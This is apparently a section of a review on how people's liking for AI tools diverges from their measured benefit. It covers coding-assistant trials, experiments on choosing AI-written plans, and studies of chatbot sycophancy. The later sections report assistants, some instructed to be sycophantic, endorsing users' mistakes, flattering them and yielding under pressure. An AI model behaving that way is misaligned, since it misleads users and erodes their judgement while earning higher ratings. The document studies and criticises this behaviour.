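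The comparison between chat and autocomplete involves more people. Participants rated chat significantly more helpful, although they performed similarly with the same model in both forms. This is consistent with a dissociation between preference and performance, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance. Judging by the spread of task times, roughly 90 people per form would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a minute per task, which is nearly as large as the full benefit of GPT-3.5.

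Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. In autocomplete, 54% of those who commented on it complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two. The delay did not significantly affect performance, so it may have lowered ratings without making people less productive.

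How long people kept suggestions after accepting them matched the productivity results more closely. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in people's code longer than those from CodeLlama-7b. Acceptance alone is a poor guide to usefulness because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to read it with proper formatting and then delete it.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

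The RealHumanEval participants rated how helpful the AI was, but they did not estimate how much time it had saved them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared such estimates with measured times in a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 developers who completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

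1. Each developer listed real work that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each task to a condition that allowed AI or one that prohibited it. Developers could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time it took.
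5. At the end of the study, the developer estimated how much AI had changed completion times overall.

When they used AI, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would take two hours without AI, these figures mean developers thought they had finished in 96 minutes when they had taken about 143.

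The measured figure comes from the regression

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast without AI, and ε is random error. The percentage change in time is *e*^β − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for difficulty, which matters because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. Without the adjustment, they took 34% longer.

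The developers' forecasts correlated with actual times at .64 for tasks with AI and .59 for tasks without it, so they had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and their overall impression contradicted even the times they had reported for each task. Their final estimate of the time saved was only four percentage points below their forecast, so they may have largely repeated what they already believed. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had not done the tasks, predicted even larger savings of 39% and 38%.

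### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers are a small sample, and the 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The true slowdown could be close to zero, but the interval excludes the 20% time saving that the developers thought they had made.

The reported times could also be wrong. Becker and colleagues checked them against screen recordings. For the same tasks, the recordings implied a 25% slowdown and the reported times implied 24%. Other ways of estimating the effect also showed a slowdown.

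A more serious objection is that developers may have done more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, although the difference was not significant (p = .16) and longer code is not necessarily better. But developers who said AI had expanded the scope of their tasks were slowed less than the others, which is evidence against this explanation.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so inexperience might explain the slowdown. The only developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. But a second developer later told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had also passed 50 hours. Including his tasks reduces the estimated benefit for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

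The study's setting limits how widely the result applies more than any of these problems do. AI helps people less when they already know a large project well, and Becker and colleagues expected that it might speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, contrasts the slowdown with a study that found a 26% increase in output. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different quantities.

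### Misjudging a tool and liking it

Liking a tool that does not help is a different error from misjudging how much it helped. A programmer can enjoy using an assistant while knowing it is slow, or dislike one and still overestimate the time it saves.

Misjudgement can nevertheless lead people to like and keep using an unhelpful tool. The trial never required the developers to use AI, so they could have stopped if they had known it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues suggest that excessive optimism may have led the developers to overuse it. Someone who never does the same task both with and without the tool has no clear evidence that it is slowing them down, and may keep believing that it saved time.

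Suppose a developer would accept 10 extra minutes to make a two-hour task less tiring. At the trial's average slowdown, AI would add about 23 minutes, so a developer who knew this would work without it. A developer who believes AI saves 24 minutes will use it and probably rate it highly. But a developer who would accept 30 extra minutes for easier work has good reason to use AI whether or not they know it slows them down.

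The trial cannot show how many developers were in each position. After it ended, 69% continued to use Cursor, but Becker and colleagues doubt that miscalibration alone explains this. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. If people judge time by effort, easier work would also seem faster, which would link the two errors. This is only a hypothesis, and Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* quotes Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, as saying that it does not fully explain the perception gap.

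### Felt and measured speed in 2026

The models in both experiments are now old, so the 19% slowdown is not an estimate for current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025, with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (95% interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

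METR considers these figures unreliable, partly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long each task took.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This assumes that developers could predict where AI would help most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because developers overestimated the average benefit, although they might still have ranked tasks correctly. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to the condition without AI. If they dropped the slowest ones, work without AI would appear faster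 than it was, and the estimated saving would be too small even if their predictions about AI were wrong.

People report much larger gains in surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. That would mean a 67% reduction in task time, far more than in the second trial, although the people, tasks and tools differed. They reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. AI can greatly speed up a task that was not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor project, without adding much value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

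The wider literature shows a similar but smaller difference. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 27 papers on AI assistants and developer productivity. They classed 71% of the 90 perception-based results as positive, compared with 55% of the 77 objective results. These results come from different studies and measures, so the difference does not prove that any particular group misjudged its speed. Some survey questions also leave no way to report a loss, because someone who disagrees that AI improved their productivity may mean that it had no effect or that it slowed them down.

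Wittig and colleagues also found that developers often criticised the tools even when productivity results were favourable, so believing that a tool saves time doesn't always mean approving of it. Five of the eight results on how people assessed the AI itself were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output.

Ratings and results sometimes agree. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 people with AI completed more of their programming tasks than 14 people without it. They also rated their own performance higher and were much more satisfied with their solutions (3.06 against 1.57), though the comparison group was small.

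Developers can also be right about their own speed while their organisation gains less. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, estimated the effects of AI from differences in when 718 firms adopted it. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, which found that AI agents working alongside developers increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

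A developer who submits code sooner may never notice the extra time a colleague spends reviewing it. Surveys can miss this time too. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), the question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so it left out time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the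 benchmarks. Because it measures the pace of model improvement, it cannot show whether individual developers judge their own time savings correctly.

Current tools probably save developers time on many tasks, but it is unknown how much developers still overestimate the savings. METR wrote in its 2026 survey report that its own trial of 16 developers was the only study it knew of that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same people on the same measure. Even if AI now helps on average, developers who overestimate the benefit could still use it on tasks they would finish faster without it, or choose the more pleasant of two assistants believing it is also faster.

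## Step-by-step plans for solving questions

The programmers in the previous experiments rated an assistant after working with it. Developers of AI models often ask for a quicker judgement, in which people read two outputs and pick the one that looks more helpful. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested how good people are at making that choice. They had 126 people choose between AI-written plans for solving maths and trivia questions, and measured how well people did with each plan.

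In the writing experiment, people reviewed the result of a plan the AI had already carried out. In this experiment, the plan gave users instructions but never the answer, so they couldn't overrely on the AI by copying its answer. Performance meant answering correctly and quickly.

### One question from start to finish

In one maths question, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, making 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game. The user had to work out how many three-pointers she averaged per game. One plan started with her total points and divided by the number of games at the end. The other converted everything to points per game first.

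The user read the question and both plans, then picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly, or marked a tie. The interface then assigned one of the two plans at random, regardless of this choice. It showed the plan one step at a time, beside a calculator or, for trivia questions, a Wikipedia search tool. The user worked through each step, with the option of typing in an intermediate answer, and then submitted a final answer. If it was wrong, they could keep trying until three minutes had passed, but only the first try counted towards accuracy.

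The 300 questions were half maths and half trivia, and each had two plans of about three steps. Users came from university courses and online forums and received course credit or $1 per question, with $50 bonuses for the 12 most accurate and fastest. They carried out plans 4,388 times, or roughly seven to nine times per plan. The paper reports 5,584 comparisons, but this total seems to count each vote twice, once for each plan. It averages about ten comparisons per plan, so about ten people voted on each pair.

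Assigning plans at random prevents a plan from getting good results just because strong mathematicians chose it. It also gives many users the plan they rejected, so researchers can check whether people do better with the plan they wanted. Having each person try both plans would not have worked, because they would know the answer after using the first.

Users could avoid their assigned plan by skipping the question or writing their own plan, and the researchers left self-written plans out of the comparison. If users were more likely to abandon a plan that looked bad, the remaining attempts would make that plan seem better than it was.

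### Separating a user's skill from a plan's difficulty

With only about eight people per plan, chance can easily give one plan the better problem-solvers. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. They treated each combination of a question and a plan as one test item. The probability that a user answers correctly is

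*P*(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the user's skill, β is the item's difficulty, and γ, called discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. When skill equals difficulty, the user has a 50% chance. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so any difference in β comes from the plans, and the plan with the lower β is the more helpful one.

Suppose γ is 1, plan A has a difficulty of 1 and plan B has a difficulty of 0. A strong user with a skill of 2 has a 73% chance of success with A and 88% with B. A weak user with a skill of 0 has a 27% chance with A and 50% with B, so B is better for both. But if three strong users and one weak user get A, while one strong user and three weak users get B, the expected raw averages are 62% for A and 60% for B, which favours the worse plan. The model can correct this because it also uses the same eight people's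 results on other questions, which show that A's users were stronger.

The researchers modelled speed in a similar way, using only correct answers. The average logarithm of the time taken is

μ + γ(β − θ),

where μ is a baseline and γ and β are rescaled for time. With a baseline of 3.5, a user whose skill matches the difficulty takes about 33 seconds. If γ is 0.5, a plan that is one unit harder raises this to about 55 seconds.

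The model doesn't require γ to be positive. If γ came out negative for an item, lower difficulty would mean worse results. This probably didn't affect the main finding, because the researchers reached the same conclusion when they ranked plans by simple averages, by accuracy alone or by time alone.

### How well choices predicted results

The researchers compared the users' choices with three kinds of AI prediction. They asked GPT-4o to pick the plan that would help a person more. They scored each plan with six reward models, which are trained to predict which outputs people will favour. They also had a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans with similar tools, and noted which plan it did better with. Random guessing would identify the more helpful plan 50% of the time.

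| Prediction of which plan helped users more | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority choice | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's choice | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models (lowest to highest) | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| Plan that worked better for the AI agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

None of the predictions reached 63% accuracy. Balepur and colleagues call this near random, which is fair for the users' choices but understates the agent's accuracy. The agent's results identified the right plan for 60% of the 300 questions, and guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts. Carrying out the plans revealed something that people missed when reading them.

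Most users preferred the less helpful plan in 129 pairs, by the paper's count. Together with the users' figures, this implies that most users preferred the more helpful plan in 152 pairs and that users were evenly split on the other 19. A split of 152 to 129 is not significantly different from an even one (p = .17).

A majority vote could hide users who know what works for them, so the researchers compared users who got the plan they had picked with users who got the one they had rejected. Both groups were about equally accurate and fast. Two-thirds of the users had made comparisons, so the test probably included about 2,900 attempts, which would give it a good chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points in either subject. Getting the preferred plan could still have a smaller benefit.

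These results show a decoupling of preference and performance rather than an inversion. Users did not pick the worse plan in most pairs, nor did they do better with the plans they had rejected.

The reward models did produce an inversion for the AI agent, which did better with the higher-scoring plan only 35% to 43% of the time. In trivia, part of the reason may be that AI preferences leaned towards plans with more steps, while the agent did worse with them. In maths, the number of steps does not explain the inversion, because it was not significantly related to either AI preferences or the agent's performance.

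The paper also concludes that reward models predict what people choose better than they predict what helps them. This was true of all six models in trivia, where they matched users' choices 60% to 66% of the time. In maths, it was true of only two models, while two matched choices and results equally well and two matched results slightly better.

### How reliable the helpfulness labels are

A perfect judge of plans would not have scored 100% in this experiment, because the researchers estimated which plan was more helpful from a handful of attempts. Suppose people truly succeed 90% of the time with one plan and 80% with the other, and eight people try each. The better plan will have more correct answers 58% of the time, the two will tie 25% of the time, and the worse plan will have more 17% of the time. Breaking ties with a coin flip would identify the better plan in about 70% of such pairs.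 The time people took adds some information, but it is noisy too.

If the labels are right with probability *r* and users pick the truly better plan with probability *q*, the share of pairs in which choices and labels agree will be

*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 70%, the observed agreement of 54% implies that users picked the better plan about 60% of the time. They would still be poor judges, but noticeably better than the published figure suggests.

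Some pairs may also have contained two equally good plans, so users had no better plan to recognise. The paper's evidence that the plans differed is that the better plan in each pair had significantly higher accuracy than the worse one. But the researchers used the same results to sort the plans into better and worse. If two plans each had a true success rate of 85% and eight people tried each, their observed rates would differ by about 14 points on average, so sorting such pairs by result would also produce a clear gap.

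The researchers also report that five runs of their statistical model agreed perfectly on which plan was better. This shows that the calculation was stable, but all five runs used the same data. To test the labels themselves, the researchers could have split the users into two halves and checked whether both halves favoured the same plans. The agent's results are the best sign that the labels contain real information, because it could not have reliably predicted labels that were pure noise.

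### Brevity and overlap with the question

Balepur and colleagues measured five simple features of each plan to find out what made a plan appealing. They used the differences between the two plans in each pair to predict which got more votes and which helped more. The table shows four of the features, with asterisks marking statistically significant estimates. Votes and helpfulness are on different scales, so the sizes of the estimates can't be compared between the two halves of the table.

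| Feature | Votes: maths | Votes: trivia | Helpfulness: maths | Helpfulness: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra step | −0.12* | −0.08* | −0.01 | −0.20* |
| Each extra word per step | −0.02* | −0.04* | 0.00 | −0.07* |
| Word overlap with the question | 0.19 | 0.30* | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Variety of vocabulary | −0.60* | −0.23 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Variation explained | 12% | 14% | None | 5% |

Users preferred shorter plans in both subjects. In maths, one extra step lowered a plan's vote share relative to its rival's by about 12 percentage points. In trivia, users also favoured plans that reused words from the question. In maths, they favoured plans with less varied wording, perhaps because a list of steps that all begin with "calculate" looks orderly.

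These features explained only about an eighth of the variation in users' votes, so most of what drove people's choices is still unknown, although the abstract describes the features as strongly linked to preference. They explained much more of the variation in AI preferences, 37% in maths and 58% in trivia. In trivia, plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step did help people more, so it was sensible to look for brevity there, and the abstract's statement that the features fail to predict helpfulness needs qualifying. Users may have favoured short plans because they expected them to be quicker, which was one of the things the researchers had asked them to judge.

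Overlap with the question is a better example of a misleading feature. The experiments found no benefit from it, but they don't rule one out, because the estimate for trivia is positive but imprecise. Readability, the fifth feature, had no significant effect on votes. Harder-to-read trivia plans helped slightly more, and the researchers suggest this is because they were more specific.

### When users preferred the less helpful plan

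The researchers read through all 129 pairs in which the majority had favoured the less helpful plan and described three patterns.

Some plans failed in ways that nobody could have foreseen. One trivia question involved finding the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search over one that split it into two. For one user, the single search returned an irrelevant page about the "Super Smash", while everyone with the two-search plan got the answer right. The preferred plan's worse result therefore reflects the search tool as much as the plan itself.

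Other plans appealed to users because of their wording. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan told users to find his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five people who searched for that phrase landed on the page for *John Carter*, a box office flop. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other. For a maths question, every user picked a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct one that ended with an apparently redundant instruction to round the result. The instruction may have been useful, because the scoring required whole numbers.

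The basketball question is the paper's example of the third pattern, a preference for familiar methods. Most users picked the plan that worked with totals, in line with common advice to add before dividing, but accuracy was 30% with that plan and 100% with the per-game plan. Familiarity may explain the choice, but the paper's working suggests another reason for the failures. It subtracts the free throws and two-pointers from 345 and gets 45, but the remainder is 135 points, which must be divided by three to get 45 shots, or 3 per game. If the plan also left out that division, anyone who followed it would have answered 9. Users would then have overlooked a missing step, which is closer to the mistakes in the writing experiment than to a bias against unfamiliar methods.

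The patterns are plausible, but the researchers already knew which plans had done worse when they looked for them. They did not examine the 152 pairs in which the majority chose well, where catchy wording and familiar methods might be just as common. If users had guessed, the majority would have preferred the worse plan in about 140 of the 281 untied pairs, slightly more than the 129 in which it did. Chance alone therefore probably explains some of these cases.

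The researchers also studied 100 failed attempts by users and the AI agent to follow the least helpful plans. Most failures came from mistakes in carrying out a correct step. One user had to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica" but counted six letters instead of seven. Checking plans for correctness would not prevent such errors, although a simpler plan might leave less room for them.

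### Choices before use, short tasks and 2024 models

Users gave their preference before trying either plan, so they were predicting which one would help, much as METR's developers predicted how much time AI would save them. The experiment therefore shows that people are poor at identifying the better plan by reading, but it does not show whether they would still like the worse plan after using it. Ratings given after use could be better informed, since someone whose search had returned the wrong film would have reason to rate that plan lower. A third of the users made no comparison but could switch plans partway through. They seldom did, so any second thoughts they had were rarely strong enough to make them switch.

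A plan could also make little difference on these tasks, because each took three minutes at most and users got roughly 80% to 90% of the answers right on the first try. On a project lasting several days, a poor plan could do far more harm, so choosing well would matter more. It is less clear whether people would also choose better, since the flaws might be larger and easier to see, or might not appear until much of the work was done.

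GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 and Llama 3 wrote the plans, and the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly without a plan. Newer models could probably answer most of these questions directly, so few people would now ask for a plan. The prompts told the models to keep the steps brief, aim for speed, and leave out specific numbers and exact calculations. This ruled out the long, detailed guidance that a chat assistant might otherwise give, and may have made the two plans in a pair more alike. Better models could narrow the difference further by making both plans good, but they could also make weak plans more convincing.

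*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found a similar mismatch between the AI-generated vocabulary memory aids that students thought were more helpful and the ones that let them learn a word faster. The paper still treats both as equally valuable goals, because students should like a memory aid and it should work. Balepur and colleagues also accept that preferences matter for plans, warning that a system trained only on results could become paternalistic.

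## Chat assistants that agree with the user

Unlike a fixed plan for a maths question, a chat assistant's answer can change to suit the person asking. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. It comes partly from training on people's ratings, and in April 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. In most of the experiments described so far, users had to catch the AI's mistakes, whereas a sycophantic assistant often confirms a mistake the user has already made. A user could therefore leave a conversation more mistaken than before and still rate it highly.

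### Advice on personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with users. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against all of these posters, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

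The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. One also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to endorse what the person had done or to condemn it. The endorsing version sided with users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

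The table shows the estimated effect of an endorsing reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
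| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people whom the AI endorsed were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to take steps such as apologising. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had endorsed. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the endorsing AI more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

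The differences in ratings are moderate. The percentages imply that people in the live chats rated the quality of the critical version at about 5.1 out of 7, which is still fairly favourable. Judging by the confidence interval, the gap in quality ratings was about a third of a standard deviation. With a gap of that size, a random participant from the endorsed group would give a higher rating than one from the criticised group about 59% of the time.

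If the forum's verdict counts as the right answer, the imagined conflicts show an inversion, because people preferred the reply that led them further from that verdict. But the earlier comparisons were between interfaces, and in the forcing experiment every design gave the same mixture of right and wrong suggestions. Here, one group received only wrong advice and the other only right advice, so some of the difference in judgement is ordinary reliance on whatever the AI said.

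Nobody established who had been at fault in the disputes discussed in the live chats. The researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, but according to their 2025 preprint of the same title, they instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" in every case. It must have condemned some people who had done little wrong. The live chats therefore can't show which group judged its own behaviour more accurately. The loss of willingness to repair the relationship still matters, because an apology can help even when the person apologising was mostly right.

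The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, it is unclear how much of the gap in ratings comes from liking endorsement and how much from disliking criticism.

People don't seem to have knowingly chosen flattery over honesty, since according to the preprint, they were about as likely to describe the AI in terms of objectivity whichever version they had used. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but did not significantly weaken its influence on their judgement.

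### Debugging with a sycophantic assistant

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophancy on a task with a measurable result. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student received two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, such as a model trained on badly unbalanced data. They had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

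1. The student inspected the program and wrote down what might be wrong with it.
2. The student rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).
3. The student discussed these ideas with the chatbot and changed the code.
4. Behind the scenes, a separate AI model that knew the solutions identified the student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The sycophantic version had instructions to support the student's ideas. The other version had no such instructions and usually corrected the misconceptions.
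5. The student rated the 12 statements again and filled in a questionnaire about the chatbot.

The researchers scored the repaired programs on data the students had not seen, with 0% for the original program and 100% for one with every error fixed. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one (p = .003). Scores with the sycophantic chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made their programs worse.

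Despite this gap in their own performance, the students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently on how helpful, reliable or enjoyable they were, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between them. With only 24 people, however, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, so it could easily have missed a preference as large as the one in the conflict experiments.

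The paper also reports that overreliance made up 47% of the interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the less sycophantic one. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because the researchers counted an interaction as overreliance only if the chatbot had confirmed a mistaken idea, which the less sycophantic version seldom did. They also knew which chatbot the student had used when they classified the interactions. The program scores are better evidence because they don't depend on this classification.

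The less sycophantic chatbot received a list of the student's misconceptions from a model that had seen the solutions. An ordinary chatbot without such a list might correct users less accurately. The researchers also encouraged students to state their own ideas, because in pilot tests the two versions behaved alike when people only asked what was wrong with the code. Sycophancy may therefore do less harm to users who reveal less of what they think.

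### How agreement can raise certainty without adding knowledge

After the students used the sycophantic chatbot, their confidence matched the facts less well, although the number of statements they judged correctly did not differ significantly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain how a conversation could affect confidence this way even if the user reasons perfectly and the AI says nothing false.

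Their example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Suppose the true rule is "any three even numbers", but a user thinks this has a 20% chance of being right and "even numbers rising by two" has an 80% chance. If 10% of the examples an unbiased assistant might draw from the true rule rise by two, its first example has a 90% chance of ruling out the user's preferred rule.

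A sycophantic assistant draws its examples from the rule the user has proposed. If the user proposes the narrow rule, the assistant offers something like 8-10-12. The user assumes that this is a typical example of the true rule, so by Bayes' theorem their belief in the narrow rule becomes

(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 98%.

A second example of the same kind raises it to 99.8%. Both examples obey the true rule, so the assistant has told the user nothing false. The user is wrong only about how the assistant chose the examples.

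Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about the average over many such users. If *h* is a possible rule and *d*₀ is what people saw at the start, then after one sycophantic example *d*₁

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

In the puzzle, the 80% of users who propose the narrow rule become more confident in it, while the 20% who propose the true rule usually see an example that rules out the narrow one. These changes cancel out, so average belief in the narrow rule stays at 80%. This holds only if people propose each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it. If everyone proposed the rule they thought most likely, average belief in the narrow rule would rise to 98%.

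Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who played three rounds of the puzzle with GPT-5.1. They varied the model's instructions and measured how people's confidence in their answer changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the assistant behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose examples that contradicted the user's idea | 14.1% | −20.6 |
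| Praised the user, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% | – |
| Chose examples that fitted the user's idea | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default assistant produced results similar to those of the assistant designed to confirm people's ideas. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the default assistant, but they lost the most confidence. That loss was appropriate, since about 70% of them still had the wrong answer.

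Several details weaken the result. People who saw examples that fitted their idea did not make significantly fewer discoveries than people who saw examples that contradicted it (p = .14), and the comparison of random examples with the default assistant was exploratory. More people also dropped out when they saw random examples, with 16% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw examples that fitted their idea. But even if 16% were also missing from the discovery figures and all of them had failed, the discovery rate with random examples would still be about 25%.

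Participants did not rate the assistant, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about preference. It does suggest why users could rate a sycophantic assistant well, since people using the default assistant had little sign that they were failing.

Political conversations show a similar rise in certainty. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Participants reported their support for policies such as gun control, and how certain they were, before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated these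 chatbots' replies higher and were more willing to use them again. Chatbots that disagreed with people lowered their enjoyment and willingness to return, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*.

A more extreme opinion on gun control is not necessarily less accurate, so those results alone don't show worse performance. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. That effect is easier to classify as an error, because a short chat about politics is unlikely to have made them more intelligent or empathetic.

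### An assistant that resists pressure but gets lower ratings

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) included an ordinary chatbot, which the conflict experiments lacked. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions, called personas. The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. The soft-sycophantic persona had to be supportive and criticise only gently. The hard-sycophantic persona had to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The baseline had no such instructions.

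The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. All four scored about the same on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for an incorrect or alternative answer.

They then ran two studies with people. In one, 200 participants each discussed three proposals with one persona. The proposals were stricter content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants then rated the assistant on five-point scales. The table shows the adjusted differences in respect and satisfaction.

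| Persona | MMLU-Pro accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy under pressure | Respect compared with objective | Satisfaction compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants rated the objective persona significantly less respectful and satisfying than each of the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26). Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, however. Accuracy under pressure was 51 percentage points lower with the hard-sycophantic persona than with the baseline, but approval did not detectably differ.

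Extra flattery may have failed to raise ratings because the baseline was already sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral. Its average satisfaction score of 4.41 also left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per persona, the study would probably have missed a difference of less than a third of a point.

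The mismatch in this study is between users' approval and the model's accuracy, rather than users' own performance. The discussion participants never saw the TruthfulQA questions, and the proposals they discussed had no correct answers. They changed their opinion ratings in roughly 37% of discussions, about equally often with every persona. The objective persona more often left people less confident (14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the baseline), but there was no way to tell whether their earlier confidence was justified.

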